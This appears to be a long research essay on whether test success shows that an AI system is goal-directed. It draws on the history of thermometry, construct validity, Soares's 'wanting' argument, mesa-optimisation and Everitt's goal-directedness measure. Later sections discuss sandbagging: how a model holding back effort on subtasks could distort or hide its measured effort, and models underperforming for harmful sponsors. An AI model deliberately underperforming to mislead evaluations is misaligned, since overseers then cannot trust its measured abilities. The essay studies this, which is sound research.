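Some circles are harmless, or at least temporary. Norton distinguishes circles that produce contradictions, circles that leave a question open, and circles that are part of a well-determined structure. Begging the question is of the second kind, and so was the circle in the chemist John Dalton's atomic theory. Dalton needed the relative weights of hydrogen and oxygen atoms to work out the formula of water, but he needed the formula to work out the weights. He settled on HO, and it took more than half a century of further research to find enough other facts to establish H₂O.

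The history of the thermometer is a closer comparison, because there the measuring instrument itself was in doubt. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book about this history, describes what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. A scientist wants to measure a quantity X but cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from an observable quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference requires a law, X = f(Y), but to test that law the scientist would already have to know the values of X. AI researchers face the same problem when they infer goal-directedness (X) from a test score (Y).

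In practice, mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had fixed the scale, but disagreed in between. When the mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, the alcohol thermometer read 44 and the water thermometer read 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tested which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. For a mixture that should have been at 40 on his scale of 0 to 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. De Luc concluded that mercury was the most accurate. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and Dalton objected that nobody had established this. De Luc had replaced one unproved assumption with another. Similarly, an AI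 researcher who replaces a test score with a classifier, but picks the classifier's examples by their test scores, still assumes that the scores measure goal-directedness.

Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another in the same conditions, instead of trying to find the true temperature. He called this requirement comparability. Mercury thermometers failed the test because their readings depended on the glass. When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with ordinary glass read 354 and one made with crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5. Air thermometers passed, as two of them filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340. Regnault had to assume little more than that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation.

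Comparability is useful for ruling out instruments, but it can't validate one. According to the NYU notes, several types of thermometer might each have passed Regnault's test and still disagreed with the others, or every type might have failed. An instrument can also give perfectly consistent readings while measuring the wrong thing. If a developer gives a model ten benchmarks that all mainly measure capability, the results will agree closely, but that won't make the benchmarks measures of goal-directedness.

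Agreement between instruments is stronger evidence when they work on different principles. In the eighteenth century, Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes on this episode, judged that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that the rivals' main strength was their agreement with each other.

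With the earlier pass rates of 80% and 20%, two tests each have a ratio of 4. If they err for unrelated reasons, the ratios multiply to 16, and a researcher who started undecided should be about 94% confident after a system passes both. If they always err on the same systems, the second pass adds nothing and the researcher should stay at 80%.

### Correcting an instrument with its own readings

Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. Investigators start from an imperfect body of knowledge, use it to build something better, and then use the improvement to correct what they started from. For example, people first ranked things as hotter or colder by touch. They built crude instruments that broadly agreed with touch, and later trusted those instruments over touch where the two conflicted. According to the NYU notes on his later chapters, Chang compares this to inspecting scratched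 glasses while wearing them.

Chang illustrates the mechanism with a problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced when he wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The mixing vessel's own temperature would distort the result, so the vessel ought to start at the temperature of the mixture, which was what Fahrenheit was trying to measure. Chang suggests guessing a starting temperature for the vessel, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment.

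Suppose the fluids are 100 grams of water at 20 degrees and 300 grams at 60 degrees, so the right answer is 50. Suppose also that the vessel takes as much heat to warm as 100 grams of water. Starting the vessel at 40, halfway between the fluids, gives a reading of 48. Starting it at 48 gives 49.6, and starting it at 49.6 gives 49.92. Each round cuts the error to a fifth of what it was.

The procedure feeds its output back in as input, but it still converges on the correct temperature because each round adds fresh water whose temperature doesn't depend on the previous guess. Without the water, the vessel would stay at whatever temperature the experimenter had picked. A classifier retrained on its own outputs is like the empty vessel. It can become more consistent, but it receives no independent information to move it towards the right answer.

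Norton's account of radiocarbon dating shows the same thing on a larger scale. Early radiocarbon dates conflicted with historians' dates for the same artefacts. Researchers traced the conflict to the assumption that objects formed in the past had started out with today's level of radioactive carbon. They used artefacts of known age to reconstruct the earlier levels and drew up a correction curve, after which each method could check the other. This worked because the historical records and the carbon measurements did not depend on each other.

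### What it would take to do this for goals

Psychologists have had to validate tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the field its standard vocabulary for this. The simplest kind of validation uses a criterion, which is an independent measure of what the test should predict. The investigator gives people the test, measures them on the criterion, and calculates the correlation. For example, trainee pilots' test scores can be compared with how well they later fly.

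Goal-directedness has no agreed independent criterion for validating a test score. Correlation with training labels doesn't validate the score if the labels depend on good test performance, because the two are then bound to correlate whether or not the test measures goal-directedness.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure, and it becomes the central concern when there is no criterion to check the test against. To assess it, Cronbach and Meehl proposed a nomological network, which Trochim glosses as a "lawful network" in *The Nomological Network*. The investigator states how the property should relate to other properties and to observable behaviour, then checks whether the test scores follow the predicted pattern. For goal-directedness, one might predict that a high-scoring system will find another route when its usual one is blocked, and will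 stop working for an outcome that has become worthless. The score should also not rise just because the system has become more capable.

Predictions like these make it possible for the test to fail. Xu and Rivera made one when they scrambled their Taxi policies and expected the ratings to drop. The ratings did not drop, so they had to ask whether the classifier or Wentworth's criterion of coherence was wrong. Philosophers associate this general difficulty with the physicist Pierre Duhem. A failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions together and does not show which one is false. Several different predictions are needed to narrow it down. Psychologists often skip this work. Ulrich Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

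For goals, the process would need a starting point. Thermometry had the freezing and boiling points of water, and a rough ordering by touch that nobody seriously doubted. AI researchers have a few cases that most would agree on, such as a small lookup table, which lacks goals, and a planner with an explicit target, which has one. The disputed systems fall between these, and Arghal and colleagues write that there is no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to them. Early thermometer makers had no established methodology either, so this need not prevent progress. On Chang's account, researchers could even begin with test scores as a crude first instrument, provided that later evidence could override them.

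It would also need a second instrument that does not go wrong for the same reasons as the first. Kagan and colleagues propose one that ignores performance altogether and sorts systems by how they process information:

- Class I systems have no memory and pass their input through without changing its character. The output is R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where I is the input, α a scaling factor that does not depend on it, and ε random noise.
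- Class II systems can remember earlier inputs and transform them in more complicated ways, but the rule for doing so is fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

Kagan and colleagues argue that membership in Class III is necessary, but not sufficient, for agency. This criterion avoids the circularity, because a system cannot enter Class III just by scoring well. It is less helpful for the question of what training produces. In the usual kind of test, the experimenter has stopped adjusting the policy, so the map agent and the turn agent both follow fixed rules and neither appears to reach Class III. The boundaries between classes are also hard to apply. The paper puts "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although these are usually two names for the same kind of device. It ultimately denies that a thermostat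 is an agent because most people would find the idea counterintuitive, so it relies on intuition to judge agency as people once relied on touch to judge temperature.

Finally, there has to be one property to measure. Regnault could treat disagreement between thermometers as error because he assumed that the air in a flask has a single temperature. Tal doubts that repeated correction will settle what well-being questionnaires measure, as it did for temperature, partly because ethical considerations also bear on what they should capture. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, adds that psychological properties vary with context and may be clusters of features instead of single attributes. Barwich and Chang (2015), however, argue in *Sensory Measurements* that the same process of correction works for tests of the sense of smell.

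Goal-directedness looks more like well-being than like smell in this respect. Luchetti describes how Gustav Fechner, who set out to measure sensation in the nineteenth century, relied on the idealising assumption that people share a physiology. Researchers who want to put a Q-table, a tree search and a language model on one scale cannot make a similar assumption. If their instruments still give conflicting results after every correction, the likeliest explanation is that "goal-directed" covers several properties, such as persistence, planning and flexibility. Researchers would then need to ask separately whether training produces each one.

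## The view that success on hard tasks shows a goal

Some tasks are so long and unpredictable that a system without a goal seems bound to fail at them. If so, the circular argument gains the premise it lacked, that systems without goals rarely pass the test. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued this in 2023 in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. People had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want anything.

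He uses "want" in a purely behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in would want to in this sense.

Long projects in the real world run into obstacles that nobody planned for. A system that drifted towards a new target at each obstacle would rarely reach its original one, so a system that reliably finishes such projects must keep returning to the same target. Correcting mistakes quickly becomes more important as projects get longer. If each step goes right 99% of the time and one uncorrected mistake ruins everything, then without correction a 100-step project succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 500-step project less than 1%. A system that corrects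 nine mistakes out of ten would complete the 500 steps about 61% of the time.

Soares's point is, as he says, almost tautological. If wanting means recovering from obstacles, then success on a task that demands recovery implies wanting by definition. But this definition has more content than "scores well", because it predicts how the system will respond to obstacles it has never met. Anyone who infers wanting from success must show that the test contained such obstacles.

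### The lookup-table objection

A large enough lookup table could in principle match any finite record of success without doing any planning. Soares's answer, which a commenter quotes in the discussion of his post, is that "Reasoners are a way of compressing plans". A plan written in advance to replace a scientist would need a branch for every possible result of the first experiment, then one for every result of each follow-up, and so on. With ten possible results at each of 30 stages, it would have 10^30 endings, and the scientist would reach only one of them.

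This rules out a table that lists every case, but not a few thousand general rules that cover 10^30 cases without listing them. If someone did build the giant table, it would recover from every obstacle, so it would want the outcome in Soares's sense. The objection works better against the stronger claim that success reveals a particular kind of process inside the system.

### Why training might favour search

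Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defend a cautious version of that stronger claim. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A table whose answers are each learned separately can never be one either. They call an optimiser produced by training a "mesa-optimiser".

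Training can find good actions in advance, by tuning a system's responses, or the finished system can find them on the spot, by searching. Suppose an environment comes in N variants, each of which needs a completely different policy. Let P be the total effort, or optimisation power, that training can apply, x the amount of search the system does for itself in each variant, and f(x) what training must spend to build a system that can do that much. The rest of training's effort has to cover all N variants, but the system can direct its whole search at the variant in front of it. The total for each variant is

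(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. Take P = 100 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x². With two variants the best x is 1, and tuning contributes 49.5 of the total of 50.5. With ten variants the best x is 5, and search contributes 5 out of 12.5. With 20 or more, the best x is 10, and training spends everything on the ability to search.

A preference for simple solutions would have the same effect. Storing a route through a maze takes one entry per turn, but a general path-finding procedure is equally short for any maze. Training on a single large maze could therefore produce a system that solves all mazes. The T-shaped maze has only one turn to store, so there simplicity favours the turn agent.

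Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model and list several considerations against it. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Searching takes time, so pressure for speed favours tuned responses. Training also works by small improvements, so it may never find a search procedure that helps only once most of it is in place. But they expect search to be more likely in systems that can store intermediate results. Today's reasoning models do this when they write out long chains of thought.

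The weakest assumption is that every variant needs a completely different policy. If the variants share features, a response tuned on one will work on others, and the formula underestimates how much tuning contributes. A benchmark with thousands of different-looking problems may contain only a few dozen that need completely different policies. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they concede that a system might search without having one, or have one without searching.

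### What success across many goals proves

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent needs knowledge of the world to succeed broadly, but not that it needs a goal. Their setting is a Markov decision process without rewards or a discount factor. It has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full current state, receives a goal along with the history so far, and responds with one definite action.

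The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals put these in sequence, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", and a goal can also include alternatives joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

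An experimenter can work out the transition probabilities of such an agent's environment by offering it a series of bets and observing its choices. Suppose the junction of the T-shaped maze is slippery, so that an attempted left turn lands the agent in the left arm only 70% of the time, and the agent can walk back and try again after each attempt. The experimenter, who doesn't know this figure, gives the agent a goal with two alternatives: try the turn ten times and land in the left arm at most r times, or try it ten times and land there more than r times. Each alternative requires a different first action, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen.

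The agent can't control how often it slips, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. When r is 6, "more than six" is likelier, at 65%. When r is 7, "at most seven" is likelier, at 62%. An optimal agent therefore switches sides at 7, which happens only if the true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The experimenter can repeat this for every state, action and outcome. With P as the true probability of a transition and P̂ as the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

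|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a true probability of one half, the largest possible error works out as follows.

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| n = 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| n = 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The 0.71 bound is worthless, because a guess of one half can never be wrong by more than 0.5. But an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at a depth of 1,001 must still have a fairly accurate model. At a depth of 1 the formula gives no bound, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for the next step. Agents can also remain ignorant of rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small P.

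In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, agents learned from increasingly long records of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater depth n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

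Testing an agent with many goals helps supply the missing premise. The turn agent still goes left when someone asks it to go right, so the test distinguishes it from the map agent without requiring the researcher to assume beforehand that either is goal-directed.

However, the theorem recovers only a model of the world, and the experimenter supplies the goals. An agent that could reach any state on request would have an excellent world model even if it did nothing until asked. Richens and colleagues add that they have not shown that the agent uses its model to plan. Their proof depends only on the agent's choices, so it also applies to a table that lists the right action for every combination of history and goal.

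Current work on agents often separates knowledge from action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and criticizes research on language-model agents for focusing almost entirely on policies. It introduces a language model trained to predict how an agent's environment will respond. In one of its two designs, this model is separate from the agent, so one component predicts and another acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes growing interest in agents that learn how the world works and use that knowledge to guide their actions. It notes that "world model" now covers everything from video generators to learned simulators, a much wider range than the transition probabilities in the theorem.

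### Goals that come with the instructions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a related objection in the discussion of Soares's post. A system may be good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X, and it may be just as helpful when asked about Y. It doesn't have to write out an enormous plan, because people can ask it again after every surprise. Such a system satisfies Soares's definition while it works on X, but its user can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments about losing control of AI depend on people being unable to do that.

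One of Soares's defenders replied that wanting comes in degrees, that suitably prompted language models do want things, and that whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question. This is a reasonable way to use the word "want". It also weakens the view considerably, because success on a long task would then show only that the system had a goal during the task, possibly one the user had typed in.

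Another commenter imagined an AI working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work. The AI might learn to do whatever the rater will approve of in the next hour, and the project could succeed without the AI aiming at anything six months away. Companies already achieve long-term results this way through employees who don't care about those results. Success may therefore show that the whole arrangement steers towards an outcome without showing that the trained model does.

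Christiano expects more capable systems to be more likely to want things. He thinks the danger comes more from high reward across a wide variety of contexts than from long tasks, because a system that gets high reward in so many contexts is likely to want reward itself or something that goes along with it.

### Many rules and no single goal

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think that an AI learns many heuristics, each triggered by its context, and that people may then find it convenient to summarise the resulting behaviour as a goal. They reject the picture of an AI with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, partly because an engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present one, and would miss shortcuts that work only for particular tasks.

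Belrose and Pope also argue that search guided by an objective doesn't guarantee pursuit of that objective. In their example, a hospital system asks a language model for N operation plans, has a classifier estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system appears to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. Belrose and Pope expect that a larger N would produce plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than cunning schemes to prevent lawsuits. The example is a thought experiment, but it shows why finding a search process in a system would not be enough to predict what the system will do.

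They mainly object to the inference from "most systems that would pass have property A" to "training will produce a system with property A". They point to networks that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has more than 400 million digits. Almost all of these functions get new sums wrong, yet training finds networks that get them right. This counts equally against arguing that training will produce goals because many different goals would earn a high score, and against expecting a tangle of memorised responses because there are more ways to build one.

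Belrose and Pope don't deny that trained systems can steer reliably towards outcomes. They disagree with Soares mainly about unfamiliar situations, where he expects a capable system to keep steering towards its target and they expect it to do whatever its combined heuristics produce.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith places most minds somewhere between flexible pursuit of a goal and behaviour he calls "sphex-ish", after a wasp famous for its rigid routines. Sphex-ish behaviour looks purposeful but breaks down when conditions change a little. Pressure to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal, while pressure to be fast in a few environments favours local heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, but then do badly at trading cryptocurrency. Carlsmith also gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's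 system for playing the video game *StarCraft*, which adapts flexibly to its opponents but is brittle in other ways.

*The Road to Wanting*, on the website of Soares's 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, accepts a similar range, from thermostats through wasps to animals with more general strategies. It argues that because general strategies overcame more kinds of obstacle, evolution kept producing animals that behave as if they want things. Whether AI training has gone as far along this range depends on what obstacles it has included, which we can't tell from a test score.

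### Coherence and scale

If long-horizon ability and wanting go together, more capable systems should pursue their targets more consistently. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer, which seems to count against this. To check that harder questions weren't responsible, they split the attempts at each question by whether the amount of reasoning was above or below the median. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors were less consistent in the group with more reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers an alternative explanation, that a longer chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers seem plausible, in which case the inconsistency would be due to the questions rather than the models.

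In the experiment closest to Soares's subject, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, step by step, as it moved towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point. Bias shrank faster than variance as model size increased, so most of the remaining error was scatter. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it over many steps. This suggests that the models pursued a target unsteadily more than it suggests that they lacked one.

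RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. RobertM also points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever make a mistake. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

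Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed about the broken model but defended the results on size. He wrote that in two of the three main settings, more capable systems make less consistent errors. One of those settings is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations, humans and AI models for intelligence and coherence, so it is little help in judging what training does. He also explained that the measure covers only the make-up of a system's errors, not the consistency of its successful attempts. Soares's claim is about successful attempts, so the results hardly bear on it.

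Another part of the paper supports Soares. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. When they averaged several of a model's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. An agent in the real world often can't undo an action and try again, so it needs another way to get back on course, which is the ability Soares describes.

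A reader of Sohl-Dickstein's earlier essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, argued that developers who select for powerful AI also select for coherence, because incoherent systems would struggle in the marketplace. The reader may be right, but assumed the disputed link between success and coherence.

### When success is good evidence

The fact that people need goals to do a task is weak evidence that machines do too. Chess, for example, once seemed to require a goal. The missing premise is that machines need a goal to do the task. If the only other evidence for it is that the trained systems that pass seem purposeful, the premise restates the training hypothesis.

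Richens and colleagues make breadth the easiest requirement to justify independently, but breadth alone shows only that a system has knowledge. Novelty alone shows even less. The addition networks solve problems that were not in their training data, and hardly anyone would say that they are pursuing correct sums.

Recovery from disruption comes closest to what Soares means, provided that training didn't include the same disruptions. A robot that has practised getting up after a thousand shoves may have learned a separate response to each one. Stored responses become a less likely explanation if it also finds another route when someone locks the door, and less likely still if it asks for help when its arm breaks. Researchers need to know what was in the training data to make this argument, and the argument gets harder to make as developers train agents on more kinds of trouble. RobertM notes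 that the leading companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve extremely difficult problems over long periods.

An agent that passed such a test would have a goal in Soares's sense, at least during the task. To find out whether the goal was the agent's own or came from its instructions, the researcher would have to change the instructions and see whether the agent kept pursuing the old target.

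## The view that success must be compared with ability

A weak Go player usually loses, but may be trying to win just as hard as a strong one. Adam Shimi makes this point in *Focus*, against people who expect a goal-directed system to achieve its goal. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would consistently lose to its successor AlphaZero, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo stops aiming to win when it plays AlphaZero.

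Shimi proposed measuring how hard a system is trying to reach a goal, which he calls its focus, separately from its competence. The researcher takes a set of states as the goal, rewards policies for reaching them, and trains many policies with varying amounts of resources, so that some are excellent and others poor. A system's focus is higher the closer its policy is to the nearest one in the collection. The distance could be measured, for example, by counting the states in which the two policies choose different actions. A player who makes the same moves as a half-trained Go program therefore has a high focus on winning, even if the player rarely wins.

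Commenters soon found two problems. First, someone who likes sweet food might bite into an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. The trained policies have already learned to avoid that fruit, so the person looks unfocused by comparison, even though they only lacked information. Second, if the collection includes the results of every possible training algorithm, then some algorithm, however bizarre, will produce any given policy, so every system will count as focused on every goal.

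Focus also does not help test the training hypothesis. Shimi reasons that any policy that results from training on a goal's reward is, by definition, aiming at that goal. A researcher who accepts this definition has already assumed that training produces goal-directed systems.

An early test of language models measured effort and competence together. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in the interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, treated goal-directedness as a combination of intention and competence. They put more weight on competence, because an incompetent agent with a bad goal does less harm. In one of their two simulated environments, a model negotiates purchases with a seller. In the other, it must choose the most profitable set of business decisions within its budget. GPT-4o did better in the business environment than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did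 better than random choice.

The scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o don't show which model was trying harder. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by overspending its budget, while GPT-4o made fewer than one. GPT-4o did badly where the most profitable choices were illegal or went against the company's values, probably because its developers had trained it to avoid harm. A score therefore reflects skill at arithmetic and reluctance to cause harm as well as effort. A commenter thought the tests looked like a general evaluation of capability. The researchers replied that they planned to break goal-directedness down into separate abilities, such as coherence and reasoning about intermediate steps. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a later paper by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, examined whether agents gradually abandon the objective they started with.

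### Measuring blocks

Everitt and colleagues wanted a measure that would not go up just because a model was more capable. They define a model's goal-directedness on a task as

GD = (actual − random) / (full use of ability − random)

"Actual" is the model's average result on the task, "random" is the average result of acting at random, and "full use of ability" is the result the model would get if it used all its abilities. A GD of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a GD of 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow.

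Nobody can observe the full use of ability directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from smaller tasks. In the task they call Information Gathering, the model works in a text-based world with several blocks on a table and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. In a separate subtask, Height Estimation, its only job is to find the height of one block. A simulation then combines the results:

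1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one run of the full task, along with the height of the tower the model built.
2. For each block, draw at random one of the errors that the same model made in Height Estimation, and add it to the block's true height.
3. Stack the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record the true height of that tower.
4. Stack two blocks at random, and record the height of that tower too.
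5. Repeat many times. The average from step 3 is the full use of ability, and the average from step 4 is the random result.

The simulation assumes that a model can pick the two largest numbers and stack those blocks. If the model makes a mistake at that step in the real task, it counts as a lack of goal-directedness.

Suppose that four blocks are 8.6, 8.2, 7.0 and 6.2 cm tall. The six possible two-block towers average 15 cm, and the tallest is 16.8 cm. Agent X measures well when measuring is its only task, so the simulation always picks the two tallest blocks and puts X's full ability at 16.8 cm. In the full task, X hurries. Half the time it uses the 7.0 cm block instead of the 8.2 cm one and builds a 15.6 cm tower, which lowers its average to 16.2 cm. Agent Y measures badly even when measuring is its only task. The simulation predicts that Y will build the tallest tower a third of the time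 and the 15.6 cm tower otherwise, for an average of 16.0 cm. Its real towers also average 16.0 cm.

| | Random | Full use of ability | Actual | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 15.0 | 16.8 | 16.2 | 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 |
| Agent Y | 15.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 = 1 |

Y's towers are lower than X's, but Y gets the higher GD because it makes full use of its limited skill at measuring.

The experiment included three other tasks. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the blocks' heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. Three blocks can be divided in three ways and five blocks in fifteen. Subtasks test how many divisions the model can list, how accurately it calculates the towers' heights, and how reliably it picks the best division from a list. Plan and Execute also requires the model to build the towers, and the Combined Task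 adds noisy measurement.

The simulations for these tasks link the subtasks in a chain. In the Combined Task, the simulated model starts with imperfect heights and considers only as many divisions as the real model listed. It then makes the real model's typical errors, first in evaluating the divisions and then in choosing and building.

### Careless measuring

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three, four or five blocks, running each setting 30 times. The newest models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. No model was fully goal-directed on Information Gathering or the Combined Task. The models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

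In one run of the Combined Task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Its towers were not the best possible. This failure is hard to explain by ignorance, since the model had written down what it should do. In an Information Gathering run, the same model measured the two blocks that looked tallest four times each and the others once each. Its readings of a single block ranged from 7.08 to 10.20 cm, so a single reading of the others could easily have misled it, but it still built the tallest tower. Because a run can succeed despite too few measurements, the measure of goal-directedness needs averages over many runs.

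GD ranked the models in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also checked two simpler signs of persistence. The height of the tower each model built when it kept falling and needed rebuilding gave a similar order, except among the Gemini models. The median number of measurements in Height Estimation also matched, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The averages matched much less well because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating themselves. The consistent rankings suggest that GD measures something stable about a model, but all of this evidence comes from stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

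Goal-directedness also differed from task performance. No model performed perfectly on the Plan and Execute task, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness on it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan, so their goal-directedness was lower.

Encouragement had a modest effect. In one version of Information Gathering, Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it". In another, they told it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first message improved its results and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than its measuring ability would have allowed.

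The AI researcher Thomas Kwa read the results differently in a short post on the *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind). He pointed out that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored over 95% and that even GPT-4 scored over 70%, which leaves too little room for the tests to show whether later models are more goal-directed. He also noted that the method needs tasks that divide cleanly into parts, where the overall result can be calculated from the results on the parts. Most work people give AI agents isn't like this. Kwa saw more promise in using the measure to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. If a model's GD is usually high but drops during a safety test, its developers should be suspicious.

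### Ability already involves trying

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of ability. Capability means what a system can do when it tries, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also notes. A result on a subtask is therefore a fair estimate of ability only if the model tried on it.

The Height Estimation task gives reason to doubt that the models used their full ability. Averaging independent readings reduces the typical error in proportion to the square root of their number, so the average of 100 readings would be about ten times as accurate as a single reading. With no limit on readings, any model that can calculate an average could get very close to the true height. But in one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three readings and gave 9.26 cm for a block that was 9.46 cm tall. The simulation treats such errors as the limit of a model's ability, although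 the model could have reduced them by taking more readings. The models' real ability was therefore probably higher than estimated, and their true GD lower.

An agent that holds back on the subtasks can completely hide its lack of effort on the full task. If Agent X took as little care in Height Estimation as in the full task, the simulation would estimate its full ability at 16.2 cm, and its GD would rise from 0.67 to 1 without any change in its towers. If it held back more on the subtask, so that the simulation predicted 15.6 cm, its GD would be 2.

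Everitt and colleagues acknowledge their assumption that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that if it were false, either the models would have measured as fully goal-directed, or the length of the larger tasks would explain the drop in their results. Language models often perform worse as the text they are working from gets longer. To test the second possibility, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash on the Combined Task with four or more blocks.

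This is good evidence that the models took more care over small tasks than large ones. It doesn't show that they did their best on the small ones, which is what the formula requires.

Later research on other tasks suggests that models often don't do their best by default. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven newer models four kinds of short writing task, such as essays and translations. In one comparison, half the prompts ended with an appeal about how important it was to do well. A panel of language models judged the texts without knowing which had been written after the appeal, and preferred those texts 76.8% of the time, excluding ties. The improvement was statistically reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Length may explain part of the improvement, since the appeal made the essays, abstracts and incident reports longer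 and the judges tended to favour longer texts. But the judges also preferred the translations written after the appeal, which were more fluent.

Zhou and Ackerman also found something close to sandbagging. When a prompt promised that a winning text would bring funding for a harmful cause, the judges preferred the resulting text to one written without any sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even with outright refusals excluded. A model that reacted like this to a subtask would appear less capable than it is, and its GD on the full task would be too high.

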